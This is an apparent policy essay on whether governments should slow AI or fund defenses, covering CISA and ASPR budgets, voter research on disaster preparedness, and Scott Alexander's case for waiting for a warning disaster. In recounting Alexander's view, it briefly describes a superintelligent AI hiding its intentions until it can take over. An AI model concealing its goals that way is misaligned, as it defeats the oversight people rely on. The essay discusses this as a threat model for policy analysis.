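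Enforcing a slowdown would itself concentrate power. A small country that followed Woodward and Rogoyski's advice and used the 64 chips recommended for Kimi K3 would probably have a cluster large enough for MIRI's inspectors to monitor. Whoever controlled the inspections could learn what others were building or accuse a rival of cheating. Zvi Mowshowitz defends the letter but accepts, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, that pacing gives some group a collective way to steer part of humanity's future. He thinks this is a reason to design the mechanism carefully rather than abandon it.

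The AI researcher Jeremy Howard sees a more immediate problem. In a comment that Willison (2026) published, he accused Anthropic of widening its lead by using its best model for frontier research while hindering others who tried to do the same. Howard opposes a slowdown, but he suggested that a company sincerely trying to slow progress should stop using its top model for that research and give everyone else access. His rule would reduce the leader's advantage, but it would also spread any dangerous capabilities the model had.

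Buterin's shutdown scheme is all-or-nothing, since the power to stop everyone is less dangerous than the power to decide who may continue. As another safeguard, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest having an AI inspect a data center and report only whether it complies, so that the inspecting government learns no secrets. Such limits would matter most for the governments that enforce the agreement. If those governments exempted their own military projects, only their AI systems would still be advancing, and their rivals would have a strong reason to sabotage them.

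## Why policy debates tend to set the defensive option aside

A government can strengthen its own hospitals, networks and laboratories without the consent of rivals, which a treaty to slow AI would need. Some advocates of defense complain that policymakers overlook this option. Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* that people commonly equated "AI safety" with checking the safety of companies' products. Their proposal was for the United States and its allies to find out what hostile users could do with the best models, then build countermeasures and prepare society. The complaint contains two claims that need separate tests: that people who debate AI policy ignore defense, and that governments don't pay for it.

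### What people recommend and what governments fund

Researchers do pay attention to defense. The International AI Safety Report 2026 gives resilience eight of its fifty pages on managing risk. It sorts measures by whether they help a society resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it or adapt afterward. Against cyberattacks, for example, multi-factor authentication keeps intruders out, dividing a network into separate parts contains them, offline backups let the victim recover, and reporting the incident helps others adapt. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also treats resilience as a pillar of risk management. But *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) says that work on AI governance has only recently taken up resilience, and warns that the term could become an empty buzzword.

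The American government has taken up defense too. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, 30 days to make defensive tools easier to get for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. It also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing of new models. As written, it is close to what advocates of defense want.

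The order provided no new money. Its one clause about grants required officials to look for existing funds that could support AI tools for detecting flaws, although the capacity to repair flaws is scarcer than the capacity to find them. Ten days later, the administration restricted Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models through export controls.

A second presidential document from the same week, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is weaker evidence of attention to defense. It mostly concerns how the armed forces and intelligence agencies will adopt AI, and how to keep AI systems secure and under the government's control. Its definition of "AI incident response" covers recovery from the failure of an AI system but not, for example, a hospital's recovery from an attack.

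Budgets are a more direct measure. About 1,000 people, nearly a third of CISA's staff, left in the first months of Trump's second term. In April 2026 the administration asked Congress to cut the agency further in fiscal year 2027, by $386 million and 867 positions according to Cybersecurity Dive. CISA's whole budget is about $2.9 billion. Some reports put the cut at about $700 million, which is the total before internal transfers and other adjustments, according to Nextgov's *Trump proposes cutting CISA election security program in FY27 budget* (2026).

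The cuts would reduce the kind of help that small organizations need most. CISA would lose 71 of the field advisers who help local governments and utilities improve their defenses. It might also carry out 240 fewer penetration tests, in which friendly experts try to break into an organization's network and report what they find. That would be a cut of about 60%, leaving roughly 160 tests. But the request also includes some increases, such as 53 new staff to work with the states and $66 million more for protecting federal networks.

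Biological preparedness shows a similar pattern. The main US agency for this work is the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), part of the health department. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from ASPR (2026) and ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request*.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole agency | 3,635 | 3,693 | 3,337 |
| Development of vaccines, drugs and tests (BARDA) | 1,015 | 1,050 | 654 |
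| Purchases of medical countermeasures (Project BioShield) | 825 | 850 | 725 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 980 | 1,000 | 938 |
| Agreements that help hospitals prepare | 240 | 240 | 0 |

Congress gave the agency slightly more in 2026 than in 2025, so the administration's proposed cuts are not settled policy. About $105 million of the BARDA cut only moves salaries to another budget line, and the request adds money for making essential medicines in the United States. But CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* reports that the health agencies estimate they need $53.5 billion for 2027 to 2029, while flat funding would give them $20 billion. Agencies have a reason to ask for more than they need, so the true shortfall may be smaller.

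Supporters of defense often compare defensive budgets with spending on AI. The backers of Stargate, OpenAI's data center project, pledged $500 billion over four years, or about $125 billion a year, which is 19 times the combined 2026 budgets of CISA and ASPR. This ratio is weak evidence that defense is underfunded, since a country also spends far more on houses than on firefighters without neglecting fires. A better question is how much harm the next dollar of defense would prevent, but Bengio and colleagues found little evidence on how well resilience measures work against AI risks.

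They found that private money for resilience was small. Microsoft and OpenAI had a $2 million fund, and AISI offered grants totaling up to £4 million. The OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion, but resilience is only one of several causes that money covers. Larger sums came later in 2026, including OpenAI's $1 billion in subsidized access for defenders.

The best measure for legislation would be the share of recent AI laws that fund defense instead of regulating developers. A few bills can't establish that share, but they illustrate the difference. In Massachusetts, OpenAI and Anthropic backed different versions of a bill that regulates frontier developers. In Congress, House Republicans introduced four bills in November 2026 to help CISA and its parent department deal with AI-driven attacks. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, the bills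 would create a board to investigate major incidents, set rules for AI agents on federal systems, give the department a formal role in protecting the technology sector, and start a pilot program to recruit experts. None would directly pay a utility to replace old equipment. MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* reports that Senate appropriators worried that AI could exploit unknown flaws at banks. Their spending bill that same month asked the Treasury for a briefing but kept its cybersecurity account flat at $59 million.

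So people do discuss defense, contrary to the complaint, but the complaint is largely right about US government spending. The budget evidence is all American, and other governments may do better. Officials readily endorse defense, especially when it costs nothing, and the explanations below have to account for the gap between endorsement and funding.

### Voters and preparation

One explanation is that politicians earn votes by helping after a disaster but not by preventing one. The best-known evidence comes from Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*. They combined election results, disaster damage and federal spending for US counties across the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, and estimated an equation of this form:

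vote share of the president's party = county effect + year effect + β₁ × damage + β₂ × relief + β₃ × preparedness + β₄ × previous vote share

The county effect removes lasting differences between counties, and the year effect removes national swings. The estimates therefore show whether a county voted differently when it received more money than usual, compared with other counties that year. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending (β₂) but showed no response on average to preparedness spending (β₃). When Healy and Malhotra left out one election at a time, the preparedness estimate ranged from −0.189 to 0.007 and was never clearly different from zero.

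Federal spending followed the votes, averaging $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness from 1985 to 2004, or about 16 to 1. Yet preparedness worked. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles was associated with about 0.11% to 0.13% less damage in the next one. Because annual damage was about 85 times preparedness spending, even this small percentage reduction was worth much more than the added spending. Healy and Malhotra estimate that $1 of preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in total.

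They suggest several reasons why voters are indifferent to prevention. Relief is often paid to particular people, while a flood barrier protects everyone a little. The barrier's benefit may also come after the president who funded it has left office, and nobody sees the floods it prevents. The same reasons apply to defenses that keep criminals from breaking into a hospital.

Other research suggests that voters are less to blame. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a study that traced opposition to people being uninformed or misinformed about the benefits of preparation, which politicians could correct. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor found in 2022 that voters care more about preparedness than legislators think, according to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*. People may also tell researchers that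 they value preparation and then vote on something else, so both sets of findings can be right.

Even if voters are shortsighted, that explains only part of the pattern. Restricting a model is also a way to prevent harm that nobody will see, so voters should be just as indifferent to it. But a restriction costs the treasury almost nothing, while respirators for essential workers cost billions. The voter evidence therefore better explains why governments underfund defense than why a debate would turn to restriction.

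### What is easy to measure and whom it is easy to regulate

Safety tests may contribute to the imbalance. A laboratory can report that a model completed an attack in a given share of runs, and lawmakers can base a rule on that number. Few tests produce a comparable number for defense, such as how many days a typical hospital takes to install a fix. The June executive order, for example, set up a classified process to measure models' cyber capabilities, with a threshold that triggers special treatment, but no process to measure how well organizations defend themselves.

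Defense can be measured. DARPA's contest counted repairs, and Anthropic's public ledger lets outsiders compare flaws found with flaws fixed. CISA's penetration tests measure defenders directly, so the proposed $19.3 million cut to them would do more damage than one would expect from its size. But these results describe many separate organizations, and they rarely produce a headline about a single product.

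A related problem is that a handful of companies build frontier models, while critical infrastructure spans 16 sectors recognized by CISA, each with many owners. Bengio and colleagues note that the benefits of resilience are spread so widely that each owner invests too little. Suppose a clinic could prevent $300,000 of expected harm by spending $100,000 on security, but only $60,000 of that harm would fall on the clinic and the rest on patients, insurers and neighboring hospitals. The clinic would save money by doing nothing, although society would gain $200,000 if it acted.

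Owners also depend on each other. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights still ran late because road and rail delays kept airline workers from getting to work. Government has the same difficulty. Prashant Yadav of the Council on Foreign Relations told CIDRAP that diffuse responsibility keeps the health agencies from setting clear priorities.

A law aimed at a few developers avoids the work of getting many owners to act, which is probably one reason such laws get attention. But governments have long imposed fire codes on millions of separate buildings, so having many owners makes a policy harder but not impossible. Defensive policy can also focus on a few companies, such as the makers of browsers and operating systems. And restriction involves more than a few developers once people can download the weights of capable models, as Toner noted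 in arguing against nonproliferation.

### Nuclear weapons and climate change

People who compare AI with nuclear weapons may start from the assumption that defense fails. Defense does mostly fail against nuclear missiles, which is why governments control the supply of uranium. The comparison makes respirators or software repairs seem irrelevant. It is hard to tell how much the comparison influences anyone, because people who already favor strict controls will find it persuasive, and it may follow their opinion rather than cause it. Eric Schmidt co-wrote both *Superintelligence Strategy*, which borrows heavily from nuclear strategy, and the defensive agenda of Zelikow and colleagues, so the comparison evidently does not prevent someone from taking defense seriously.

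Climate policy suggests another reason people avoid discussing defenses, which is that preparing for harm can look like giving up on preventing it. *Lifting the taboo on adaptation*, a 2007 *Nature* paper by Roger Pielke Jr. and three colleagues, described how many advocates of cutting emissions had for years avoided discussing sea walls and better drainage for fear of weakening the case for cuts. Pielke and his colleagues thought this silence did harm, because emissions cuts take decades to affect the climate and people were becoming more vulnerable for other reasons, such as building on coasts. In parts of the Philippines, emissions cuts alone would not have stopped the flooding, because groundwater pumping was lowering the land by several centimeters or more a year while the sea rose by 1 to 3 millimeters.

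AI closely parallels the climate case, because a hospital with old software and missing passwords would still be exposed if nobody ever released another model. But there is little sign of a similar taboo in AI policy. Anthropic, which wants mandatory tests of powerful models, also ran the largest program for defenders. Bengio and colleagues present resilience as a complement to safeguards on models, so that society does not depend on any single measure. The fear behind the climate taboo may still affect people who want to halt superintelligence altogether, since a government that feels well prepared might see less need for a halt. Their worry is reasonable if resilience would fail against a superintelligence and officials don't understand that.

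### Who gains from each position

A more cynical explanation is that the companies with the most influence profit from restriction. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that both companies have warned Washington about powerful open-weight models. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, say the result could be regulatory capture, rules that protect the largest companies from competition. The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep* calls Anthropic's likely motive a "familiar monopoly strategy" to restrict others' access to the technology while keeping unrestricted access for itself.

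The other side has financial interests too. The chip makers and cloud companies behind the July letter gain from open weights, and security companies gain when organizations spend on defense. Financial interests alone therefore probably don't explain why policy debates tend to set defense aside.

Only some kinds of defense have commercial backers. A security company can sell a tool that scans for flaws, but nobody earns much by paying a volunteer to review reports or by persuading a school to open its windows. Commercial interests may therefore explain why certain defenses lack support better than they explain why defense in general is neglected. They also poorly predict the positions of individual companies, since OpenAI has both warned officials about open-weight models and signed the July letter.

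A motive is a reason to discount someone's testimony, but not a reason to think they are wrong. Suppose a company would warn about open models 95% of the time if they were dangerous and 80% of the time if they were not, because the warning helps its business either way. Someone who began with even odds should raise their estimate that the models are dangerous to only 54% after hearing the warning. If a disinterested expert would give the same warning 90% of the time if the models were dangerous and 20% of the time if they were not, the listener should move to 82%. The company's warning is very weak evidence, but it never lowers the estimate below 50%. And if the company publishes an experiment that others can repeat, the result counts for as much as anyone else's. The same reasoning applies to Nvidia's argument that open weights help defenders.

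### Considering defense and rejecting it

Some people talk mostly about restriction because they have thought about defense and expect it to fail. They might believe, for example, that vaccines would come too late in an engineered pandemic, or that no defense would stop a superhuman AI, and they may be right. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

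But such a judgment should be specific about the defense and the threat. The argument about vaccines does not apply to DNA screening or a stockpile of respirators, which a government can have ready before an attack. Someone can also reject defense against superintelligence and still favor it against criminals. People who have weighed defense carefully will usually support at least the cheap measures, so a blanket dismissal suggests that the person making it has not weighed defense carefully.

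Officials who cut defensive budgets can make a similar argument. At his confirmation hearing on November 19, Michael LoSapio, the nominee to lead CISA, declined to promise to ask for more money. MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats* quotes him as doubting that "more money means more security" and preferring to spend it on the right solutions. His general point is fair, since people know so little about which measures work. But it is a weaker argument for cutting penetration tests, which help show where the money should go.

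### Alexander's case for waiting

Scott Alexander accepts that the public resists preparation and bases a strategy on that resistance. He considered whether people who worry about AI should campaign against open-weight models in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He calls himself neutral. He doubts that open weights will last but sees a real benefit in AI that people own instead of borrowing from a company.

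He takes the September 11 attacks, Covid and the Hugging Face incident as evidence that the public "hates preparing for impending threats" but loves reacting once they have happened. He concludes that campaigning for restrictions beforehand uses up goodwill and usually fails. He would do it only where waiting for the first, smaller disaster (the "foreshock") would be too late.

He thinks superintelligence passes that test. A system intelligent enough to take over would hide its intentions until it could win, so there might be no smaller disaster first, and the research needed to make such a system safe could take years. He thinks hacking fails the test because, although criminals with open-weight models might do billions of dollars of damage, he expects the government to panic and ban the models long before society collapses. Similarly, he argues that AI will make biological attackers twice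 as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so an anthrax attack that kills two people instead of one could prompt a ban in time.

Alexander acknowledges a weak point in his argument. Biological attacks are so rare, and AI improves so quickly, that nobody may attempt one in the interval between those two levels, in which case the first attack would be the catastrophe. He thinks it more likely that AI will make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone will be enough to get the public's attention.

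The size of this risk depends on how often attacks occur and how long the interval lasts. If warning attacks happen at random, then

chance of no warning = e^(−warning attacks per year × length of interval in years)

The figures in the table are illustrative. A warning attack has to be serious enough to alarm people, and investigators have to trace it to AI.

| Warning attacks per year | Interval of 6 months | Interval of 2 years |
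|---|---|---|
| One every two years | 78% | 37% |
| Two a year | 37% | 2% |

Alexander's strategy is fairly safe if attacks are frequent and progress is slow, but the warning probably never comes if attacks are rare and progress is fast. He finds the history of bioterrorism reassuring because most attackers fail, but that history also makes the warning less likely.

A ban also can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, so the strategy works only if the first alarming attack happens while the best released model is still far from being able to cause a catastrophe. A hacking attack might come early enough, but a government that responded by banning cyber tools might leave biology models alone.

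Alexander's claim about the public fits some of the evidence. The administration had shrunk CISA for years but changed course in late November 2026, after the disclosures of Black October and a series of large technology outages. IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* reports that CISA had waived its hiring limits, added more than 200 people and expected to add over 400 more. The administration also required federal agencies to fix some especially dangerous flaws within three days. But this reaction strengthened defenses rather than producing the ban Alexander expects.

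Policymakers also tend to prepare for the threat that has just appeared. In Healy and Malhotra's data, federal preparedness spending per person doubled after September 11, from $1.75 to $3.55 over an election cycle, because of new firefighter grants that were mostly about terrorism. Without those grants, it fell from $1.59 to $0.53. The same may be happening in cybersecurity. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, suggested in November that the rush of AI-discovered flaws might have drawn attention away from the need to withstand every kind of failure, according to Starks (2026) in *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems*.

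Alexander's strategy concerns restrictions and does not require waiting to build defenses. Cleaner air and tested backups do not take away anyone's model, so they should use up much less political goodwill than a ban. They would also limit the damage from the foreshock he is willing to accept.

### Restrictions written in a crisis

If governments act only after a disaster, they will act in a hurry. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs studied how the US government grew through two world wars and the Depression. In each emergency, the public demanded action and officials took new powers. They gave up only some of those powers when the emergency ended, so the government never returned to its earlier path. Officials could later use the remaining powers for new purposes. In 1933, President Roosevelt closed the nation's banks under a law that Congress had passed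 in 1917 to control trade with wartime enemies.

The ratchet, as Higgs calls it, has exceptions. The United States ended food rationing within two years of the end of the Second World War, and the export order against Fable 5 lasted 19 days. Some powers that outlast a crisis are also worth keeping. Higgs was a critic of big government, but readers who don't share his view may see deposit insurance, which also dates from 1933, as a lesson learned from the crisis.

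Alexander's account still points to a problem with waiting. An order to a few AI companies takes effect in a day, while a new ventilation system takes years, so frightened officials will choose the order. A crisis can therefore lead a government to restrict AI even if nobody deliberately neglected the alternatives. The restrictions would probably be broad, since officials would not yet know what had gone wrong, and they could leave the most capable models with only the executive and a few approved firms. The supporters of open weights whom Alexander wants to give a chance could face stricter rules than they would have had to accept before the crisis.

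Legislators can reduce this danger by deciding in advance what evidence triggers an emergency restriction, which models it covers, who can challenge it in court and when it ends. The investigations board in the House bills would help, because it would look for the cause of an attack without the power to regulate. Starks (2026), in *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*, expects Democrats to examine the CISA cuts closely after winning both chambers in November. That scrutiny may also give defense more attention before the next crisis.

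An expiry date suits an emergency restriction, because supporters have to justify keeping it, but it suits a defense badly. The main US law on sharing information about cyber threats was due to lapse in 2026, and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, reported that a short-term package would extend it only until December 11. A company deciding whether to build a system for sharing warnings with its competitors needs to know that the law will still be in force next year.
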